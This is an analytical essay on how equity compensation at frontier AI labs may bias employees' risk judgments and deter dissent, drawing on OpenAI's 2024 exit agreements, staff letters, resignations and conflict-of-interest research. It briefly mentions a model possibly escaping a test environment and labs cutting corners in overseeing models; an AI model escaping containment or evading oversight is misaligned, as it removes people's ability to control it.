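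Colleagues also influence beliefs, since someone who eats lunch every day with people who think a risk is remote will hear more arguments for that view. Kovarik suggested that dividing information among teams could stop anyone from seeing the full danger. Gao doubted that this explained much at OpenAI and gave more weight to promotions and resources, which go to people whose work is obviously useful to the company. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, told colleagues in his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, that they constantly faced pressures to set aside what matters most, and he did not mention money.

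Fear can also keep people quiet without changing what they believe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just fired, wrote that the company's handling of the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, an outsider who hears fewer warnings from OpenAI cannot tell whether its staff are less worried or more afraid to speak.

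Belief in a company's mission is the rival explanation hardest to separate from equity. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, divides lab staff into those who think AI will kill everyone unless they help and those who think it will save everyone because they help. Both groups have a reason to want their own lab to lead. One commenter on Kovarik's essay pointed out that staff at many labs think their own company would use power better than any company that replaced it. They cannot all be right, and a researcher with no shares could hold this belief as firmly as one whose shares are worth millions.

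On 1 December 2026, about three months after leaving Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh described a bias of this kind in an open letter to his former colleagues, "The paradox of competitive altruism". According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, he argued that Anthropic keeps advancing the frontier largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead. He worried that this gives people inside the company a standing incentive to think badly of rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because Anthropic would have less reason to race if OpenAI turned out to be trustworthy.

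Zarkesh described a motive to stay ahead, not to get rich. He had once called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind", and he came to think that he too had prejudged Altman. Talking to hundreds of people in AI and the media after he left made him more confident that he had been right to go. His experience fits the idea that colleagues and mission shape beliefs, but it is one person's account of his own mind, and a person who has just left a company has reasons to find fault with it. His account also doesn't rule out an effect from equity. Thinking the worst of competitors justifies staying ahead, which raises the share price, so the mission and the money would push an Anthropic employee toward the same conclusion.

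The explanations make different predictions about when low estimates should appear and who should hold them.

| Explanation | When estimates fall | Whose estimates are lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | After the grant, with a rise after a sale | People with the most to lose |
| Selection | Before the first day of work | New hires as much as veterans |
| Colleagues | Gradually after joining | Members of unworried teams, whatever they own |
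| Belief in the mission | When rivals are close behind | People who trust their own lab most |

Simply comparing large and small shareholders would not separate these explanations. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and Anthropic's largest shareholders are mostly people who joined early. They may be more worried about safety than recent hires despite their wealth.

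### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By Monday, more than 730 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

OpenAI's employees had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December and that the investors had not yet wired the money. Thrive was proceeding on the assumption that Altman would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The Loadstar, citing The Information, reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected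 the sale to happen, at least at that price. The sale was back on after Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put it at up to $1 billion and possibly more. If current staff had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

Some of them later said that they had never wanted to go to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report in which current and former staff mentioned the money they would lose by moving. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, adds that some felt pressure to sign.

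But the signatories also had reasons unrelated to their shares. According to PYMNTS, they wrote that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations and lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Mira Murati, who signed, testified in 2026 that Altman had at times deceived her, but she wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman, also signed.

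Nearly everyone signed, so there are very few non-signatories to compare with those who did. Suppose 300 employees had joined too recently to sell any shares in the sale. Even if all 40 or so people who did not sign came from this group, about 87 percent of the group would still have signed. That would suggest the sale was not the only reason for signing, but new hires also hoped to sell later, and they could see what their colleagues were doing. Money, loyalty, peer pressure and anger at an unexplained decision were all reasons to sign.

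The letter is also little evidence of how risky employees thought AI was. They were deciding who should run the company, and the board had not told them that Altman's leadership made a particular model dangerous. An employee might have thought AI very dangerous and signed because she trusted Altman more than the board or expected safety work to suffer if the company collapsed. The episode is better evidence that a large financial interest can accompany collective action than that it changes beliefs.

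### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, staff at several labs signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that appears at first to count against the bias argument. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had soon signed, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

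Andrew Trask compared early signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, about five times the 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The rate at OpenAI was 3.3 percent. If equity strongly suppressed concern, Anthropic's rate should have been low, because its staff had so much at stake in one company's models.

Company culture could easily produce that gap. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed, so an employee could sign without fearing her boss. The rates also include salespeople and recruiters who may never have considered signing. An employee who did not sign may have missed the email, distrusted the government, or thought the risk was low.

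More importantly, signing cost shareholders very little. The statement called for preparations for a slowdown across the whole frontier, not for the slowdown to begin. Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does best by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if all the labs slow down together, each can keep its place and its shares may lose much less. So a researcher whose equity had lowered her estimate of the risk could still sign.

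The statement does show that many people with large holdings will publicly say the risk is real, but not how large they think it is, since someone who puts it at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign. To learn about equity's effect from the list, a researcher would at least need to compare signatories and non-signatories who joined the same lab at about the same time but held different amounts of equity, and outsiders do not know how much each person held.

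### A direct test

A survey comparing risk estimates at different labs would not isolate the effect of equity either, because selection alone could produce the differences. A better study would follow people at one lab and ask for numerical risk estimates before and after a change in how much they stood to lose. It would include questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a model will escape a test environment within a year, and questions about long-term risks, where the bias should be larger if ambiguity increases it.

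Vesting dates are convenient for the study because the company sets them in advance, but vesting does not reduce a person's exposure to the share price. It mainly reduces how much money they would lose by leaving. If estimates rose just after a large block of shares vested, that would suggest that this potential loss had been lowering them. To test whether exposure to the share price matters, the study would have to include people who sell their shares.

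Anthropic's 2025 tender offer would have been a good opportunity to test whether equity lowers researchers' risk estimates. Staff needed two years of service to take part, so investigators could have compared people with 23 months of service and people with 25. The two groups joined at almost the same time and saw the same evidence, but only the longer-serving group could sell up to 20 percent of their holdings. If equity does lower estimates, that group's should have risen relative to the other's. The comparison would have to include everyone eligible, even those who kept their shares, because people who already fear a disaster may be more likely to sell.

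The study would need a manageable number of participants. With a single round of questions, it would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces that to about 145 per group. Few labs have that many researchers within a month or two of a cutoff, so investigators would probably have to widen the window or combine several sales.

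A null result would be hard to interpret. Someone who sells a fifth of a $10 million holding still has $8 million in the company, and she may keep an opinion she formed over several years even after the incentive that helped form it has weakened. In the cleanest test, a lab would randomly assign new evaluators pay packages of equal value, in either cash or stock, and have both groups judge the same test records. Some records would come from the lab's own models and some from a rival's, with the labels switched for half of the evaluators. Loyalty to the employer would make both groups more lenient toward records labeled as the lab's own. If the evaluators paid in stock were even more lenient toward those records, the difference between the groups would be the effect of equity.

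## How pay raises the cost of dissent and departure

An employee can lose money by acting on a safety concern even when her judgment of the danger is correct and unbiased. Suppose she is sure that her lab's next model is unsafe. She can object internally, resign quietly, or resign and criticize the company publicly, and each choice puts a different part of her pay at risk.

### Four ways that pay deters action

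An employee who leaves a lab normally forfeits all her unvested equity. Suppose she joined two years ago with a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years, and the share price has since tripled. Half the grant is still unvested, so resigning would cost her $6 million. She would lose the same amount whether she left over a safety disagreement or to look after a sick parent.

A contract can let a company cancel an employee's vested equity, even though she has already worked for it, if she breaks a condition such as a promise not to criticize the company. Such a clause deters speech more than departure, since someone who leaves and keeps quiet loses nothing. It can also last much longer than a vesting schedule.

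A private company also has power over people with vested equity because it decides who may take part in its tender offers. If it excludes a former employee, she still owns her shares but can't use them to buy a house or pay a lawyer. She may have to wait years for the company to go public.

Employees also care about pay they have yet to receive. A researcher who stays and objects to a release depends on her managers for raises, bonuses and new grants, and they can give her less without mentioning the objection. If she leaves, she gives up any future grants from that lab, and other labs may hesitate to hire someone who has criticized her last employer.

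| Pay at risk | If she leaves quietly | If she leaves and criticizes the lab | If she stays and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | She loses it | She loses it | She loses it if the lab fires her |
| Vested equity, where the contract allows cancellation | Safe if she accepts the lab's terms | At risk | At risk if the lab fires her |
| Access to share sales at a private lab | Usually safe | At risk | Usually safe |
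| Future pay | She loses it at this lab | She loses it at this lab and perhaps at others | It may shrink |

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Faster vesting lets a worried employee leave with more of her grant, but any promise she made to keep silent still binds her. Releasing her from that promise doesn't restore the unvested shares she forfeited by leaving.

Some employees speak out even when they hold shares they can't sell. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and a lock-up had ended. The next morning, according to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he wrote publicly that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. He did this even though the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. But Ho was warning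 about the labs' finances, and nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI had made his right to sell depend on his silence.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, or signed it and later broke it. Piper, who had seen the exit papers, reported that signers could never criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week.

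Documents that Vox published five days later show that OpenAI got this power from the incorporation documents of the holding company through which its staff held their profit participation units. A departing employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. OpenAI could also reduce the vested units of anyone it fired to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose which holders could sell in a tender offer.

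In a general release, a former employee usually only gives up legal claims against the employer, so staff who noticed the 60-day rule when they joined could easily have taken it for a formality. But their exit papers also contained a promise not to criticize the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about the agreements, reports that signers also became personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused OpenAI.

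In practice, OpenAI sometimes allowed much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first version. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and said instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed, which would have left him with units he had no way to sell.

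Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. OpenAI says it never canceled anyone's vested units, and no reported case contradicts this, but it had no need to carry out the threat against employees who gave in. Business Insider noted that people who join young companies often accept lower starting salaries in return for equity. Canceling vested units is therefore close to taking back wages. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

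### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that its exit papers should not have mentioned the possibility. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

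The documents that Vox published on 22 May made these statements harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

Chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature shows only that he could have known about the terms and was responsible for them. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* went further than the evidence in taking the documents as a sign that he did know. Kwon's position is weaker, because his letter stated the condition in plain language. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

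An employee with a week to decide stood to lose the same amount regardless of which company leaders had known about the clause, and whether the company had planned it carefully or copied it from a template that nobody checked.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, and said it would drop them from its standard exit papers. It did not release people from mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Outsiders could not count the rest, because a secret agreement may bar a person from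 saying she is still bound by it.

OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised to let people take part if they criticized it or refused to sign. Until it did, a former employee with $2 million in units still had a reason to be careful about what she said.

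### The complaint to the securities regulator

Some insiders thought OpenAI's agreements were also illegal. In June 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. A letter dated 1 July then urged the SEC's chair to investigate. US rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI broke those rules by making no exception for such reports in its non-disparagement clauses. They said it also broke them by requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

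OpenAI's changes in May did not resolve the complaint. The SEC had penalized other companies over similar wording even when they agreed to correct it, starting with the engineering company KBR in 2015. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule.

Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to reporters, said that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigation, and the number of times since 2023 that employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities. That number could have shown whether the consent rule had affected anyone.

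The complaint has no known outcome. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements since then. Regulators often close inquiries without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether the agreements were legal.

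### Current terms at the main labs

When OpenAI abolished its vesting cliff in December 2025, its applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had shortened its cliff a few months earlier. Both labs were competing hard for staff at the time, which probably explains the changes better than a wish to make dissent easier.

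Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any of their equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*, an interview with Jacob Coxon after he resigned in September 2026. One critic of the company has claimed, citing private information he could not share, that Anthropic offered at least one employee a large sum for a secret promise never to disparage it. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in 2024 that the company had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, had never tied them to vested equity, and was removing them. An employee who turns down such an offer gives up an extra payment on leaving, whereas employees who refused OpenAI's terms stood to lose pay they had already earned.

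Once a company is listed on the stock market, it can no longer decide who can sell its shares. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind can already sell without a tender offer, and former Anthropic employees will be able to once the company's lock-up ends. Former OpenAI employees mostly still need a tender offer to sell.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign exit papers that included a non-disparagement clause.

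Kokotajlo said his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. TIME put it at about $2 million. He wrote online that it was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and confirmed to a reader that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, they had no more than about $300,000 in other wealth.

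Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI in the future, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. Even though he refused to sign, the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still applied. Some readers of his post asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One reader replied that a person who has secretly promised not to criticize a major lab should not lead any work on AI policy, so Kokotajlo's independence was probably worth more than the donation.

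Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, but he kept it. Many accounts say he gave up the money, and for a time he believed he had. Piper's first article said he had to surrender it. But within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he had kept his, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

That June he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks without reprisal. They argued that labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI.

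### Jacob Coxon

Coxon gave up unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a long post warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with it (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

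Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he kept none of it. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

The size of Coxon's grant is not public, but two more months would have given him only a small part of it. Suppose he had $4 million in restricted stock vesting over four years, valued at $25.91 a share, the price investors paid in the April tender offer. After six months he would have earned an eighth, or $500,000. At the listing price of $83, that eighth would have been worth about $1.6 million and the whole grant about $12.8 million. He would have had to stay until 2030 to collect the rest.

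Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors. But he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh complained of a similar attitude at Anthropic in his open letter that December.

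In the same interview Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which might benefit if Anthropic lost staff or customers. But his warning was an odd way to profit from that stake, because he accused both companies and the restraint he wanted would probably lower OpenAI's value too.

### What giving up equity proves

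Someone who gives up a fortune over a danger very likely believes the danger is real, because a person who was pretending would seldom give up so much. Suppose an employee says her lab's work is dangerous, and an observer thinks she is as likely to be insincere as sincere. Suppose also that 20 percent of sincere employees would give up $2 million over the danger, but only 2 percent of insincere ones would. If she gives up the money, the chance that she is sincere rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent. If she keeps it, the chance falls only to about 45 percent, because most sincere employees would also have kept it.

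The numbers are invented, but the imbalance holds whenever few people of either kind would make the sacrifice. An employee may stay because her family depends on the equity, because she plans to give it away, or because she thinks she can make the lab safer from the inside. Someone who sells her shares before speaking out may be making sure she can afford the consequences. Selling also removes a reason to soften her criticism of the company, though critics might object that she has profited from work she calls dangerous. Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They gave up less than he did, but that is little reason to think they were lying.

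Sincere people can still be wrong. The mortgage managers who bought extra homes in 2005 also backed their beliefs with their own money, and then house prices collapsed. Of two researchers who see the same test results, one might put the chance of disaster at 50 percent and resign, giving up $2 million. The other might put it at 1 percent, stay, and keep every share she could have sold. Both would have staked a lot of money on their estimates, and at least one estimate would be badly wrong. An insider's opinion is worth something because she has seen things that outsiders have not, but forfeiting her equity gives her no new information about the model.

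The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the researcher expected to lose when she made the decision. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but his refusal is still good evidence of his sincerity because he could not count on OpenAI backing down. A researcher who moves to a rival that replaces her unvested stock can truthfully say that she forfeited millions, even though the move may have cost her nothing. Someone who thinks, as Ho does, that the stock might fall by half would also value her forfeited shares below the market price. Attention can be a reward too. Nothing suggests that Coxon wanted fame, but a post with 115 million views could create opportunities for anyone.

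The person's reason for giving up the money also matters. Kokotajlo showed that he cared a great deal about being free to criticize OpenAI, and he was open about not yet having a specific criticism to make. Coxon showed that he took the general danger from AI seriously. His sacrifice can't support a charge of misconduct at Anthropic, because he didn't make one.

### Why the same sum deters some people more than others

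Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more she already has. A simple version, logarithmic utility, sets the value of wealth W at ln(W), the natural logarithm of W. A loss then lowers this value by ln(wealth before ÷ wealth after), so the drop depends on the fraction of her wealth she loses. Losing half lowers it by ln(2), about 0.69, whether she started with $1 million or $100 million.

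Suppose one researcher has $2 million in equity and $200,000 in other savings. If she gives up the equity, her wealth falls from $2.2 million to $200,000, and her log utility falls by ln(11), or about 2.40. If a richer colleague with $5 million in other savings gives up $10 million in equity, her wealth falls from $15 million to $5 million, and her log utility falls by ln(3), or about 1.10. The colleague loses five times as much money, but her utility falls less than half as much.

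Cash from earlier equity sales can make a large difference to an employee who gives up equity. Suppose the poorer researcher first sells a fifth of hers, the limit in Anthropic's 2025 tender offer. If we ignore tax, she has $600,000 in savings when she gives up the rest. The table compares her with the others and with Kokotajlo's family, whose figures are his own estimates.

| Case | Wealth before | Wealth after | Cost |
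|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer researcher | $2.2 million | $200,000 | 2.40 |
| Kokotajlo's family, if he had lost the equity | $2 million | $300,000 | 1.90 |
| Poorer researcher who first sells a fifth of her equity | $2.2 million | $600,000 | 1.30 |
| Richer researcher | $15 million | $5 million | 1.10 |

The same arithmetic helps explain why a company can deter people with a threat it never carries out. Suppose the poorer researcher thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that her lab would cancel her equity if she criticized it. Her expected loss in money is $200,000. Her expected loss in utility is a tenth of 2.40, or 0.24, which is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $470,000. She might well sign a non-disparagement agreement to avoid that risk, even though she thinks the company is probably bluffing.

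The figures so far leave out future earnings, which change the result considerably. If the poorer researcher expects to save another $3 million from later jobs whatever she does, giving up the equity reduces her total from $5.2 million to $3.2 million, a cost of only 0.49. If speaking out means that no lab will hire her and she can save only $1 million, the cost rises to 1.47. A bad reputation among employers may therefore deter a young researcher whose skills are in demand more than losing her shares would.

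Logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption that doesn't fit everyone. Some people get used to an expensive life and find a loss harder to bear as they grow richer. Others care so much about the issue that the cost barely affects them. Kokotajlo had little other wealth and refused to sign anyway, while many people with far more have stayed at their labs and said nothing in public. Two or three famous resignations can't show how wealth affects dissent, because nobody hears about the people who considered resigning and decided they couldn't afford it.

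Anthropic's listing may provide better evidence. If the cost of leaving has kept worried people at the company, more of them should resign or speak out once they can sell much of their vested stock in spring 2027. Some people will leave because they no longer need to work, so researchers would have to distinguish those who raise safety concerns from those who just retire. Some worried employees will probably stay even then, because options worth billions of dollars will still be unvested.

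## Disclosing, recusing, divesting or refusing equity

An evaluator who wants to stay at her lab can disclose her equity, limit how much depends on her own judgment, recuse herself from some decisions, sell her shares, or refuse the equity in the first place. The later options are much more demanding than the earlier ones, and the evidence for disclosure, the easiest, is poor.

### Disclosure

An evaluator could disclose her stake by stating in a model's safety report that she owns between $5 million and $20 million of the company's stock. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on some kind of disclosure. Disclosure is meant to lead readers to give her conclusions less weight.

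Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea with jars of coins. One participant estimated what a jar was worth and earned more for being accurate. An adviser suggested a figure, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisers' incentives were disclosed, their suggestions became more biased, and the estimators did not discount them enough to compensate. Suppose a jar holds $20, and an adviser who would have suggested $24 suggests $28 once the estimator knows about his incentive. If she would have accepted $24 without the disclosure, but now takes $3 off his suggestion because of it, she guesses $25, which is a dollar further from the true value.

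An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel freer to act in his own interest because the other person has been warned about his conflict of interest. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and reported that each can make advice more biased.

Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow it, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could ignore the advice in private. Members of the public can privately ignore a published safety report, but a manager who doubts an evaluator's conclusion may have to tell the evaluator.

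Even if disclosure does not affect the evaluator, her readers still have a hard problem. They must estimate how far the conflict has influenced her advice and then correct for it, as Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, points out. If she puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 percent and discloses $10 million in stock, a reader cannot tell whether she would have said 1.1 percent or 5 percent without the stock.

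Other researchers have found that disclosure can help under some conditions. According to Cain and Banker, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when people got feedback on the advice and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure helped where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

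Cain and Banker argue that these experiments mostly show that disclosure deters lies. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so an adviser who went outside it was plainly lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, bad advisers had to pay a penalty whenever the other person sought one. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction matters for AI. An evaluator estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe has no such range, and nobody may ever find out whether the estimate was right. Disclosure should help more with claims that outsiders can check soon after a release, such as whether a model refuses certain dangerous requests.

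Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The public can't choose among evaluators in this way, because the lab decides who tests an unreleased model. Disclosure is still a useful first step, since people can't ask an evaluator to step aside over a stake they don't know about. But a lab may treat it as the last step, and Cain and Banker think this may be the most serious harm that disclosure does.

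### Judging before learning the stake

The motorcycle case and the commission experiment suggested that a stake biases people less if they learn about it after forming a view. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested this on advisers who recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2. For product B, the chance was either 80 or 40 percent, with equal probability. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B and could earn a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product.

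A draw of $0 made the worse version of B three times as likely as the better one. B was then worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A, so advisers with a commission on B had a conflict of interest. Advisers with a commission on A had a conflict when the draw favored B. Among all advisers with a conflict, 79 percent recommended the product that paid them if they learned about the commission before they saw the draw, compared with 62 percent if they saw the draw first.

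That is a useful reduction, but most advisers still took the commission. Advisers who saw the draw and the commission on the same screen behaved much like those who had seen the commission first, so the benefit seems to depend on forming a view before learning of the stake. Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold made no significant difference, though these extra groups were small and the largest commission was only $15.

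Many advisers did not want the protection of seeing the draw first. When it cost a third of the commission, 30 percent paid for it. In a separate group, 41 percent paid the same amount to see the commission first. But advisers who wanted to see the commission first gave fewer self-serving recommendations when they were required to see the draw first. A lab that made this procedure compulsory could therefore protect the judgment of people who would not volunteer for it.

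An evaluator knows who employs her and roughly what her shares are worth, but a lab could still hide which model produced the test records she grades. It could mix records from its new model with records from older models and competitors' models, and have her grade them all before learning which was which. This should work reasonably well for deciding whether a particular answer was dangerous, but not for the final release decision, because the people who make it have to know which model they are releasing.

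### Stopping criteria and outside review

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, advises labs to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing each other. A team can apply the same method to a single release, for example by agreeing before testing starts to delay a model if it completes more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. Suppose it completes 23. An evaluator who hopes for a release could otherwise ask herself whether 23 is really so bad, but under the agreement she has to show that at least three of the successes should not count. She has little room to do that if the team has also agreed on how to identify faulty tasks.

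Early criteria may also be easier to agree on, because nobody yet knows which product they will delay. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the highest risk level, "Critical". A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others, at least some of whom presumably held equity, argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two levels unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted one.

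Written criteria are less useful if the people who wrote them can change them later. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, discusses complaints about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics said Anthropic had missed its own deadline for defining certain warning signs and had weakened a security requirement. Carlsmith had not investigated the complaints in detail and thought the changes might have been reasonable. But he saw the possibility of such revisions as a reason not to rely too heavily on voluntary policies, especially as competition increases.

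Requiring benefits to far exceed costs gives some protection against biased estimates. Saunders would not accept a risky action whose benefits were only 1.1 times its costs, but he might accept one whose benefits were ten times its costs. Suppose a release would bring benefits of $2 billion and expected harm of $3 billion, but a biased evaluator puts the harm at $1 billion. The release would pass if benefits only had to exceed the estimated harm, but fail if they had to be ten times as large. The stricter test would also block many releases that do more good than harm.

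Saunders also wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in high-risk decisions, and independent reviewers to check the case for going ahead. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, whether or not they hold equity. But outsiders know less about the model, and if the lab chooses and pays them, they may favor the lab, as the forensic experts favored the side that hired them. A regulator or an industry body could reduce this bias by assigning reviewers to labs.

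### Rules for auditors, judges and officials

Some professions have binding rules on these matters rather than leaving them to the individual. The Securities and Exchange Commission sets independence rules for auditors of listed US companies, and federal statutes cover judges and executive branch officials.

| | Auditors | Federal judges | Executive branch officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings they must avoid | Any direct investment in a client, and any material indirect one | No general ban on owning stock | No general ban, though some agencies bar stock in the companies they regulate |
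| When they must step aside | When they or their close family have such an investment | When they, a spouse or a minor child at home own any part of a party to the case | When a matter would directly and predictably affect their finances or those of a spouse or minor child |
| Small holdings | No exception for stock in a client | No exception, but most mutual funds do not count | Exemptions for some small holdings and diversified funds |
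| Who can waive the rule | The client cannot | The parties cannot | The official's superiors can, if they judge the interest too small to matter |
| Tax relief on a forced sale | No equivalent relief | Can postpone capital gains tax | Can postpone capital gains tax |

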